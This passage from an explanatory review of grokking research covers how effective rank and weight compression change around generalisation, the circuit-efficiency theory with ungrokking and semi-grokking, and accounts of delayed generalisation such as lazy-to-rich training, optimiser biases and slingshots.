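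Sivasankar also points out that a change proves little just by happening before grokking. All 179 runs that grokked had memorised their training data first, and on average memorisation preceded grokking by longer than agreement among neurons did. Anything that changes while a network fits its data will precede grokking. Networks whose neurons agreed early also didn't generalise much earlier than the rest (the rank correlation between the two times was 0.18). Mehendale and Chopra found a similar problem with a measure of how closely the weights resemble single waves. It rose before grokking, but it also rose in all seven of their transformers that didn't grok in the time allowed. Restricted loss is better evidence than these signals because it measures whether the emerging structure would produce the right answers.

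### Effective rank

The measures so far track new structure as it forms. Other measures track how much of the network's capacity is in use, and the most common is effective rank.

A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions. The amounts are its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The ordinary rank counts the singular values that aren't zero, which is of little use for trained networks because almost none are exactly zero. Effective rank gives less weight to small ones. Divide each singular value by their total to get shares pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and then calculate

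effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Suppose two matrices have four singular values each. In matrix A they are 1, 1, 1 and 1, so each value's share of the total is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. In matrix B they are 10, 1, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and the effective rank is about 2.2. Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 4, but B stretches inputs ten times as much along one direction as along any of the other three.

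Some researchers square the singular values before calculating the shares. This leaves A at 4 but lowers B to about 1.2, so effective ranks from different papers aren't always comparable.

### When the weights compress

Researchers agree that networks become simpler around the time they grok, but disagree about exactly when. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured simplicity by the compressed size of a network's weights. They first coarsened the weights as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed them with standard methods. A network that follows a simple rule should compress better than one that has stored arbitrary answers. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, it stayed high and the networks didn't generalise.

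Yunis and colleagues reported in 2024 that test loss falls when low-rank solutions appear in all the weight matrices at once, according to Truong's *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026). *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also links the two, finding neither grokking nor low-rank weights without enough weight decay. Truong disagrees about the timing. In every kind of network Truong studied, the rank fell somewhat before grokking and kept falling for a while afterwards before it settled.

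Truong trained small networks without attention on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, far beyond the point where they generalised. Each run held the parameter norm at a fixed multiple of the norm that an unconstrained network has when it groks. In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, the effective rank of the embedding was about 50 when test accuracy first reached 90% and eventually fell to about 7. Across the runs that compressed, the effective rank at the transition to generalisation was typically three to five times its final value, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer trained on the same kind of task.

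A researcher who measured the effective rank only at the transition could miss differences that appear later. Two of Truong's settings had nearly the same rank at that point, 46 and 48, but with further training one fell to 12 and the other stayed at 42. The network that stayed at 42 never quite generalised, and its test accuracy levelled off near 99%.

The delay before the rank settled was about 17,000 steps for multiplication and 18,000 for addition, roughly as long as the networks had taken to grok. In the transformer, the median delay was about 27,000 steps.

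LayerNorm makes a large difference to this delay. It is a standard component that rescales each token's representation to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Truong compared two transformers that differed only in whether they had it, and calculated how much of the total fall in rank was complete at the moment of grokking:

(rank at the start − rank at grokking) / (rank at the start − final rank).

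The fraction was 0.87 without LayerNorm and 0.25 with it. Rescaling may let a network give correct answers before its embedding has become simple. Truong tested this with a third transformer that rescaled only the embeddings, and the fraction was 0.90, so rescaling the inputs alone doesn't explain the effect. Because the comparison used few random starting points, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

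Mehendale and Chopra report a much shorter lag. Their 29 transformers all fitted the training data within 250 steps but grokked anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000, so they could check whether compression follows memorisation or generalisation. The effective rank of one weight matrix, which feeds the layer of neurons, fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset of grokking, however late the onset came, and the correlation between the two times was 0.99. If compression followed memorisation, it would have come at about the same step in every run.

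The difference in effective rank between networks that grok and those that don't is visible only when the first 4,000 steps are excluded. By then, weight decay has shrunk the random starting weights to 2% of their original size, which alone lowers the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network groks. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the rank fell by a further 60% in the networks that grokked and by only 15% to 23% in those that didn't.

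The lags of 900 and 27,000 steps are compatible because they mark different points on a curve. Truong measures the time until the rank has completed 90% of its fall from the value at grokking to the final value. For a network that falls from 50 to 7, that point is a rank of about 11. Mehendale and Chopra record the moment of fastest change, which can come much earlier. For example, a quantity that decays exponentially falls fastest at the start but takes 2.3 time constants to complete 90% of its fall.

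The set-ups also differ. Truong measured the embedding and squared the singular values, while Mehendale and Chopra measured a later matrix and did not square them. Mehendale and Chopra also stopped training at step 25,000. A network that grokked at step 21,000 had 4,000 steps left, so their data could not have shown a lag of 27,000 steps.

Their more detailed timings also suggest that the claim of Yunis and colleagues is approximately right. The steep part of the fall began about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was already around 34%, and 63% of the fall came after the onset. On a plot of the whole training run, the fall would appear to coincide with the jump. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* describes a later separation on two language-like tasks, one with nested brackets and one that translates commands into actions. The gap between the two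 largest singular values of an attention matrix was still small when the networks grokked, and it kept growing long afterwards.

Sivasankar usually finds structure before the jump, DeMoss and colleagues find that complexity falls during it, and Truong finds that the rank settles long after it. These findings are compatible if the network first builds the new circuit and then gradually discards what it no longer uses. Agreement among neurons tracks the first stage, while effective rank and compressed file size mostly track the second.

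### Counting the directions that matter

Effective rank describes the weights whether or not the network's answers depend on them. Mehendale and Chopra therefore also deleted the weakest directions of each matrix and recorded the smallest number of remaining directions that kept the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. In their transformers, each matrix needed 27 to 53 directions 3,000 steps before the onset, 11 to 17 at the onset, and 8 to 13 at the end of training. They call this narrowing subspace crystallisation.

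Counting the directions needed to preserve *accuracy* would have been easier, but that count can mislead. In a simpler network without attention, trained to minimise squared error, it fell from 110 to 65 soon after grokking, while the number of directions needed to preserve the outputs stayed at about 122. The margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, had grown, so the researchers could delete more directions before any answer changed, even though the outputs still depended on those directions.

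### Does low rank cause grokking?

If a network generalises because it becomes simpler, forcing it to be simple from the start should speed up grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product of two thinner matrices, which limits the number of directions it can use. The product form itself also changes how training proceeds, so they compared each limited network with a control that had the same form but no limit. They trained five networks for each setting, and the averages below include only those that grokked.

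| Limit on directions | Input weights: runs that grokked | Average onset (step) | Embedding: runs that grokked | Average onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished transformers need only about 13 directions in the input weights and 8 in the embedding, so most of these limits leave enough room for the final solution. A limit of 32 on the input weights made almost no difference, and tighter limits made grokking slower or less reliable. Limits on the embedding prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. A few limited networks grokked somewhat earlier than the control, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because the averages exclude every failed run. A limit of 32 on the embedding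 did more harm than the tighter limit of 24, which suggests that five runs per setting are too few for fine comparisons.

In the simpler network, rewriting the first matrix as a product, with no limit on rank, brought grokking forward from about step 12,500 to about step 1,700. Limiting the rank to 32 directions then delayed it to about step 4,100. Without the unlimited product as a control, the limit would appear to speed up grokking, because the limited network grokked three times as fast as the original. Compared with the control, it took more than twice as long.

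Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is "a signature of grokking rather than its cause". Their experiments support the claim that low rank doesn't make a network grok sooner. They are less conclusive about compression during the transition itself, because a limit imposed from the first step also restricts the network while it is still memorising and forming a circuit. Settling that would require letting a network form its circuit and then preventing it from compressing. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026), which studies training with an explicit penalty favouring low rank, also makes no causal claim, on the grounds that the order of events isn't enough to establish one.

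### Longer training without a richer representation

After a network has generalised, further training can keep changing its weights for reasons that have little to do with the task. In Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network, the effective rank of the first matrix fell from about 115 at step 20,000 to about 105 at step 100,000, although test accuracy was already 100%. The fall was caused by the optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients plus a tiny constant. Once the gradients are small enough, only the constant matters. With the constant raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, the rank rose slightly to about 118 instead of falling. A late fall in rank therefore does not necessarily mean that the network is still refining its solution.

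Truong found another late change in networks with weak weight decay. The embedding's rank stayed at about 22 for a while after grokking, then dropped to about 4 as the parameter norm roughly doubled. A researcher who stopped training before the drop would have taken 22 for the final value.

Further training can undo generalisation. Truong recounts that Prakash and Martin trained networks far beyond the point of grokking and found that test accuracy can collapse back to chance while training accuracy stays perfect, which they named anti-grokking. They also compared several internal measures, including the size of the weights and the sparsity of the activity, and some of these did not reflect the collapse.

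Image classifiers show a different kind of loss, in which the differences between images of the same class fade from the representations. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training classifiers after the networks had stopped making errors on their training images. In the last layer before the logits, the representations of all the training images in a class drew closer to a single point, the class average. The class averages moved towards an arrangement in which every pair is separated by the same angle, which is about 96 degrees for ten classes.

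This means that the distance within each class shrinks towards zero and Golwala's ratio grows without limit. Golwala suggests that the stable clusters in grokked networks may be related to neural collapse, but leaves the question to future work.

Giving 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 the same representation does no harm in modular addition, because they have the same answer. But a network that maps photographs of a sleeping cat and a running cat to the same point has discarded information about how they differ, which it didn't need to predict the labels. Equal angles between classes also discard the relations between them, since cats end up no closer to dogs than to trucks. The last layer retained less and less about each image during this stage, yet Papyan and colleagues report that accuracy on new images improved.

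## Why the general solution replaces the memorised one

The best-tested explanation for why a network replaces memorised answers with a rule is that memorising takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma, Shah and colleagues argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that the generalising circuit produces equally large logits from smaller weights, so the optimiser gradually strengthens it and weakens the memorising circuit.

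### Two forces on the weights

With weight decay, the optimiser minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (parameter norm)².

The constant α sets the strength of weight decay. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a network with perfect training accuracy can still lower it by scaling up its logits. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the right answer's logit is 10 above all the others. The cross-entropy is then about 0.005, and doubling every logit cuts it to about 0.0000002. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which increase the weight decay term. Training settles where scaling up the logits further would raise that term by at least as much as it lowered the cross-entropy.

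Suppose the network contains two circuits that both answer the training examples correctly. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits per unit of parameter norm. Strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other can lower the norm without changing the training answers or even the cross-entropy. This shift greatly affects how the network answers new examples.

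This account of grokking needs three ingredients:

- The task has a generalising circuit as well as a memorising one.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

The third ingredient is the least well explained. In an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Varma suggested that a network can memorise each example independently, whereas several parts of a generalising circuit must be in place before any of them helps much. This can't hold for every task. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a post on the blog infinitefaculty, points out that networks often learn shared structure faster, because more examples push the weights towards it, and more consistently. If the third ingredient is missing, the theory predicts generalisation without a delay.

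### A simulation with two lookup tables

Varma and colleagues checked that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking by simulating a model with only two circuits, both fixed lookup tables. The general table gives the right answer everywhere, while the memorising table gives the right answer on training examples but a confident wrong answer on test examples. Training can only change how strongly each table contributes to the logits, with strength w_G for the general table and w_M for the memorising one. On a training example, the right answer's logit is w_G + w_M. On a test example, the right answer's logit is w_G and the memorising table's wrong answer has logit w_M, so the model answers correctly once w_G overtakes w_M.

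To control the speed of learning, the researchers made each strength the product of two numbers. The gradient for one number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows learning. The first number starts at zero for both tables, and the second starts at 0.005 for the generalising table and 1 for the memorising table. The first training step therefore changes the generalising table's numbers 200 times less. The researchers varied the second number's starting value and the parameter norm that each table needs at strength 1.

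| Setting | Norm at strength 1 (generalising, memorising) | Starting value (generalising, memorising) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1, 2 | 0.005, 1 | falls after a long delay |
| Generalising table less efficient | 4, 2 | 0.005, 1 | stays high |
| Both learned equally fast | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | falls at once |

With all three ingredients, the generalising table starts to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. It then takes over from the memorising table, and the total parameter norm falls.

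The memorising table needn't disappear completely. Multiplying every weight in a simple network with κ layers by c multiplies its output by c^κ, so Varma and colleagues assume that a table with strength w has a parameter norm of w^(1/κ) times its norm at strength 1. The penalty therefore grows as w^(2/κ). If κ is 2 or more, the penalty per unit of strength doesn't rise as a table gets stronger, and the cheapest arrangement gives all the strength to the more efficient table. If κ is below 2, each extra unit costs more than the last, so it is cheaper to divide the strength between the tables. They prove that each table's share is then proportional to

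(norm at strength 1)^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

The simulation uses κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. With norms of 1 and 2, the generalising table ends up 2³ = 8 times as strong as the memorising one. The ratio doesn't depend on α.

The simulation shows that these ingredients are sufficient to produce grokking, but not that real networks work this way. Varma told Filan that treating the circuits as independent is "completely unrealistic", because the two share many weights in a real network. Test accuracy in the simulation also jumps straight from 0 to 100%, while in real networks it passes through intermediate values. Varma attributes those intermediate values to the generalising circuit being more confident on some inputs than on others.

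A real run nevertheless followed roughly the same course. In one randomly chosen transformer learning addition modulo 113, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm peaked. The norm then fell while both circuits' logits rose until about step 1,500, by which time the generalising circuit's logit was larger. Test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Varma and colleagues attributed the part of the logits made of the circular method's cosines to the generalising circuit and the rest to the memorising circuit, which tends to overestimate the generalising circuit.

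### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue that whether the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to change for almost every new example. On average, the change can't make it more efficient, because a more efficient circuit that fits the larger dataset would already have been the better choice for the smaller one. A generalising circuit already gives the correct answer for the new example, so its efficiency stays the same.

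The following numbers are invented. Suppose that, for logits of a given size, memorising costs 2 units of squared parameter norm per training example, while the rule costs 600 units in all. With n examples, the two costs are equal when

2n = 600, so n = 300.

Memorising 100 examples takes 200 units, a third of the 600 that the rule needs. Memorising 1,000 examples takes 2,000 units, while the rule still needs 600. The two are equal at 300 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this case. The theory predicts grokking for datasets well above that size. Well below it, weight decay favours the memorising circuit, and longer training on the same data shouldn't help. A small task may have too few possible examples to reach its critical size. The table for addition modulo 5 has only 25 entries, and if its rule also needed 600 units, memorising the whole table would take only 50.

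Changing α, the strength of weight decay, multiplies both penalties by the same factor. With 1,000 examples, the penalties are 1,000 for memorising and 300 for the rule when α = 1, and 100 and 30 when α = 0.1. The two penalties are equal at 300 examples in both cases. The theory therefore predicts that the strength of weight decay affects how long grokking takes but not the critical size.

Varma and colleagues used one-layer transformers to test how the parameter norm needed to produce the same logits changes with the size of the dataset. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. To isolate the rule, they trained networks on large parts of the addition table and checked that the cosines accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. As predicted, the required norm grew with the dataset for the memorising networks but not for the generalising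 ones. The results varied widely between random starting points, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some generalising ones.

### Ungrokking

If networks grok because the general solution needs smaller weights than memorisation, grokking should be reversible. Below the critical dataset size, memorisation needs the smaller weights, so a grokked network that continues training on a subset below that size should return to memorising. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they call ungrokking, and then tested for it.

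The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 entries of the addition table, then continued training on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 entries, with ten random starting points for each size. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Final test accuracy changed sharply with subset size but very little with the strength of weight decay. On nine other tasks, test accuracy also dropped in many cases, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the drop came at the same subset size whatever the weight decay.

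Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is different because the researchers only removed examples from the training data. It also differs from the anti-grokking that Prakash and Martin found, in which test accuracy collapses without any reduction in the data.

This is the strongest evidence for the theory, because rival explanations don't predict it. As Varma pointed out to Filan, if grokking happened only because a network found the right representation, removing data afterwards should make no difference. The result also means that a network can lose a representation that matches the structure of the arithmetic while its training accuracy stays perfect. Whether it keeps the representation depends partly on whether using it is still more efficient than memorising the remaining data.

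### Semi-grokking and the trouble with a single threshold

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might settle on one of them or on a mixture that answers only some new examples correctly. The theory allows both outcomes for the same reason that the simulation can end with one table or two. Settling on a mixture produces semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy.

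To look for semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly showed it at the end of training, and the example they highlight ended at 83% test accuracy. Others plateaued at a middling accuracy and later generalised fully. One network, trained on 1,532 examples, reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its parameter norm then dropped suddenly, and its test accuracy rose to 100%. They suspect that the network had developed a more efficient version of the generalising circuit.

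Six runs out of 200 are modest support for a stable mixture, especially as the researchers expect many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training. The experiment is stronger evidence that several generalising circuits exist, with different efficiencies. For modular addition, these circuits may use different frequencies.

The critical size also depends on a network's history. One semi-grokking run reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had already grokked fell to about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the task, these dataset sizes should be similar. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. In a related experiment on small datasets, networks that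 started from a grokked solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the random starts had evidently not led to the best solution available.

The theory gives no formula for the critical size, so researchers estimate it from experiments. Varma and colleagues put it well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measures how much of a task's data a network with about 12,000 parameters must see to grok, and describes the critical size as the mechanistic counterpart of that threshold. The two can differ because the observed threshold also depends on how much training the network gets.

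### Grokking without weight decay

The theory depends on weight decay, but in Power and colleagues' division run, the network grokked without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. Without weight decay, α is zero, so neither circuit is penalised and the theory doesn't explain why training would favour one over the other.

Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training already has a weak tendency towards solutions with a small norm, and that weight decay adds to it. This would explain why grokking gets slower as weight decay gets weaker but still happens without any. The idea is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. Filan proposed a suitable test, which is to take a network that has grokked without weight decay and continue training it on smaller and smaller subsets of the data. Varma agreed that the theory predicts ungrokking there too,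 although the size of the dataset might not be the right quantity to vary. For now, the evidence supports circuit efficiency as part of the explanation when weight decay is present, which is also how Varma and colleagues describe it.

### Efficient does not mean simple or true

Parameter norm is only one measure of simplicity, so the theory does not support the broader claim that training favours simple explanations and that these tend to be true. Varma mentioned to Filan a 1993 argument that connects a penalty on squared weights with the length of the shortest message describing a model, but the argument assumes that the weights follow a bell curve. A network might also face limits on how many neurons a circuit can use, or on how well the circuit tolerates interference from other circuits. A circuit with a low parameter norm could do poorly on either of these measures.

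The most efficient solution can be wrong. Below the critical dataset size, memorising is more efficient, but it gives wrong answers for nearly everything outside the training data. Above that size, weight decay favours the most efficient circuit that fits the training examples, whether or not it matches the process that produced them. Suppose a network learns addition modulo 113 only from pairs whose sum is below 113. Ordinary and modular addition give the same answers on all these pairs, so efficiency would decide which one the network learns, and the data could not correct a wrong choice. Even when two circuits agree on every input, as the clock and pizza procedures can, efficiency may favour one for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

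In modular arithmetic, the memorised and general solutions differ unusually clearly in efficiency and learning speed. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of both. Without a clear gap, training can still favour efficient circuits without causing a sudden change in accuracy.

### Keeping a rule and its exceptions

In many tasks, a network needs to memorise some things permanently. English speakers add "-ed" to form the past tense of "jump" but have to remember "went". The theory of Varma and colleagues doesn't imply that a network should discard such exceptions, because weight decay can remove a memorised answer without raising the cross-entropy much only if the rule already supplies the same answer.

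In the invented example from before, suppose that one training example in ten is an exception and that storing an exception still takes 2 units. For n training examples, learning the rule and storing the exceptions takes 600 + 0.2n units, compared with 2n for memorising everything. The two totals are now equal at about 333 examples instead of 300. With 1,000 examples, the combination takes 800 units and full memorisation takes 2,000.

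In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová study whether one network can both generalise and memorise well. Each input in their model is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers, which is the rule. With probability ε, the label is +1 or −1 at random, which makes it a fact to memorise. The learner isn't told which labels are facts. Farné and colleagues measure its errors separately on new inputs that follow the rule and on the facts it saw in training.

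For the learner, the facts resemble labelling mistakes, but it is also tested on them, so ignoring their random labels means failing half of the test. A linear model, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, can't do well on both halves. With the rule's exact weights, it would get about half of the facts wrong, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule.

Kernel regression can do better. It computes a weighted sum of a very large number of fixed non-linear features, which amounts to comparing each input with every training example. In high dimensions, a simple kernel that behaves like all the others they study measures the similarity of two inputs as

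μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²,

where ρ is close to zero for two different random inputs and close to 1 when an input is compared with itself. The linear part, with strength μ₁, lets the model combine weak evidence from many examples and so learn the rule. If ρ is 0.01 for a typical pair, then ρ² is only 0.0001, so the second part has almost no effect except when a training example comes up again. It works like a private label for each example, and the model can use it to store a fact without disturbing its other answers much.

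The balance between the parts determines whether the model has to compromise. For models trained to minimise squared error, Farné and colleagues prove that the best balance is

μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

The right-hand side is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and 5.3 when half of them are, so the model needs more capacity for memorising when there are more exceptions. If the ratio is too low, the model learns the rule best with some regularisation, which makes it forget some facts, while if the ratio is too high, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. When the ratio equals the right-hand side, the model recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel of this kind trained on squared error. With ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, its error on new inputs is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. With the hinge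 loss, another common choice, the best settings for the rule and for the facts are close but not identical.

An exception can still distort the rule around it. Cheng (2025) studied simple models that learn to rank items in a hierarchy where one pair violates the order. The models memorised the exception and generalised successfully, but they gave comparatively higher ranks to the later items enclosed by the exceptional pair.

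These kernel results concern fixed features and the solution that minimises the loss, so they don't explain how a network learns its features or why grokking takes so long. To test whether learned features help, Farné and colleagues built a similar task from photographs. The networks had to tell cats from dogs, but 1,228 of the 6,144 training pictures showed cars with random labels. After training each network without weight decay, they froze its representation and refitted only the final linear layer with different amounts of regularisation.

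With a random, untrained representation, the final layer that did best on new cats and dogs failed to give a substantial fraction of the cars their assigned labels. Training a two-layer network improved performance on both the new animals and the cars, though some conflict between the two remained. With a trained four-layer network of similar size, the final layer with the lowest test error still gave every car its assigned label, so the network could generalise well without losing its memorised exceptions. Farné and colleagues don't claim that the extra depth alone was responsible, and they leave open how training produces such a representation.

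## Why generalisation comes so late

Circuit efficiency explains why weight decay favours a rule over memorised answers, but it assumes that the network learns the rule slowly and doesn't explain why. Once a network fits its training data, the gradient of the loss is close to zero. After that, either something other than the loss moves the weights, or the small remaining gradient moves them very slowly. Researchers disagree about which of these happens and about what eventually makes the network generalise.

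### Large initial weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the size of the weights at the start of training. They trained networks at many fixed values of the parameter norm, rescaling the weights after every step. The training loss was high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones, giving an L-shaped curve. The test loss was lowest near one norm, w_c, and rose on both sides, giving a U-shaped curve.

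A network that starts with a norm w₀ well above w_c quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data but generalises badly. The gradient almost vanishes there, and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights. With learning rate η and weight decay γ, the norm reaches w_c after about

ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ) steps.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.03, halving the norm takes about 77,000 steps. Raising weight decay to 1 reduces this to about 2,300 steps.

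The researchers checked this on a small network trained to reproduce another network's outputs. When its weights started at twice the usual scale, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and generalised sooner with more. Weight decay didn't affect how long the network took to fit the training data, but the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay. When the weights started at half the usual scale, the network always generalised quickly.

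The researchers produced grokking on ordinary data in the same way, by shrinking the training set and enlarging the initial weights. A network trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits fitted them quickly but generalised much later. A network trained to classify 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative, with initial weights six times the usual size, fitted them within 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000. A network trained to predict a chemical property of 200 molecules, with initial weights three times the usual size, had a sharp drop in test loss around step 10,000. The effects were weaker than in arithmetic and disappeared when the initial weights were the usual size. The molecule network had no weight decay, so something else must have lowered its test loss.

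Arithmetic networks grok with ordinary initial weights, which seems to contradict the theory. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argue that the right weight norm depends on the representation. With a good representation of the numbers modulo p, the later layers have to distinguish on the order of p cases instead of p², so smaller weights are enough. The usual starting norm is then in effect too large. When they trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 with the weight norm held at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

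Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, raise a good objection. In many standard networks, multiplying all the weights by the same factor rescales the logits and leaves every answer unchanged. Any set of answers possible at one norm is therefore possible at every other, so the norm can only affect which solution training finds. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes the causal link between the norm and the delay as unclear.

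### From lazy to rich training

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues propose a reason why the starting norm affects what training finds. In lazy training, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly each weight affects the output at the start of training. This formula keeps the gradient fixed, so the network can only form weighted sums of features it happened to have before training, whereas in rich training the features themselves change.

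A network with a single weight shows why output scale matters. Suppose its output is α(w² − 1), w starts at 1, and the target output is 1. With α = 1, w has to rise to 1.41, and the effect of w on the output grows by 41%. With α = 100, w only has to rise to 1.005, and its effect on the output grows by 0.5%. A large output scale lets a network fit its data before its features have changed much. Large initial weights do the same because they also enlarge the output.

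Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a network starts out "lazy", fitting the training data with initial features that suit the task poorly, and learns better features later. They demonstrate this on a task in which each input is a list of D random numbers and the target is half the square of a fixed weighted sum of them. To generalise with its initial features, a network needs a number of examples that grows as D², whereas a network that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to D. When the training set is between these two sizes, the network can fit it with the initial features but predicts new inputs well only after learning better ones.

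When a two-layer network was trained on this task with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, its test loss first rose because the network was fitting a linear function of the inputs, although the target has no linear part. The loss fell later, when the weights aligned with the relevant direction. In networks whose initial features suited the task worse, the test loss took longer to fall but ended lower, because these networks had to learn new features.

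The most informative experiments changed only the output scale α. On a one-layer transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, lowering α shortened the delay continuously until it vanished, and raising α lengthened it. On MNIST, with the enlarged initial weights from *Omnigrok*, lowering α also removed the delay, even though the initial norm stayed the same. This is fairly strong evidence that large initial weights cause a delay by making training lazy.

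Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked while its parameter norm rose, a counterexample to theories that require the norm to fall. Their own theory doesn't predict how long the lazy period lasts or how much data a network needs to leave it. *Position* (2025) concludes from this work that grokking is "a special case of a poorly initialized setup" that better scaling can avoid.

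### Early and late biases of the optimiser

Lyu and colleagues proved a version of this account, including the suddenness of the change. They studied networks whose weights start at α times some fixed values, with α large and a small weight decay λ. If time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the change comes near

(1/λ) ln α.

Until shortly before this time, the network gives the same answers as the best lazy model. Shortly afterwards, its weights approach a solution that meets the standard conditions for fitting the data with the smallest possible norm. The optimiser's bias therefore changes during training, and a network groks if only the later bias suits the task.

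The change is sudden because weight decay shrinks the weights exponentially. By time t, it has reduced the starting weights to about αe^(−λt) times their fixed values. While this factor is large, the weights amplify the output so strongly that a tiny change in their direction can fit the data, and the network stays lazy. The amplification is gone by time (ln α)/λ, when the factor has fallen to 1.

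Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a 97 × 97 multiplication table, scaled so that its entries lie between 0 and 1. They trained a model on 5% of the entries. In the lazy period, adjusting one entry leaves almost all the others unchanged, so the model fits the entries it was trained on and fills nearly all the rest with zeros. A solution with a small norm has to share weights between entries, which suits a multiplication table because every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The training loss fell within about 10 steps, and the test loss fell after about a million. For their settings (α = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001), the formula gives about 230,000 steps, about a quarter of the observed time. This error is tolerable because the theorem describes the limit of very large α.

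The late bias can also be wrong for the data. In another of their models, the late bias is towards solutions that rely on few inputs. When three of 100,000 inputs determined the label, the model grokked. When the label depended on a weighted sum of all the inputs, with a wide gap between the two classes, the same kind of model reached 100% test accuracy early and later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. They call this misgrokking. Whether longer training helped depended on whether only a few inputs determined the label.

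The theorem requires weight decay. Lyu and colleagues found that without it their networks still generalised eventually, but not suddenly. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimated that grokking with cross-entropy, plain gradient descent and no weight decay would take around 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Power and colleagues' division run also had no weight decay, and it took about a million steps.

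### Slingshots

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, investigated what changes the weights in runs like that one. They trained a transformer on modular division without weight decay, using Adam, a common optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients plus a tiny constant ε. The network fitted the training data by about step 300, but test accuracy did not begin to rise until after step 100,000.

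In between, the last layer went through repeated cycles, which the researchers call slingshots. In each cycle, its weights grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the growth stopped for a while. The network's representations changed little while the weights grew but rapidly at the spike, when test accuracy also tended to jump. When the researchers raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the slingshots disappeared, and the network still hadn't generalised after 500,000 steps. They concluded that without regularisation, grokking "almost exclusively happens at the onset of *Slingshots*".

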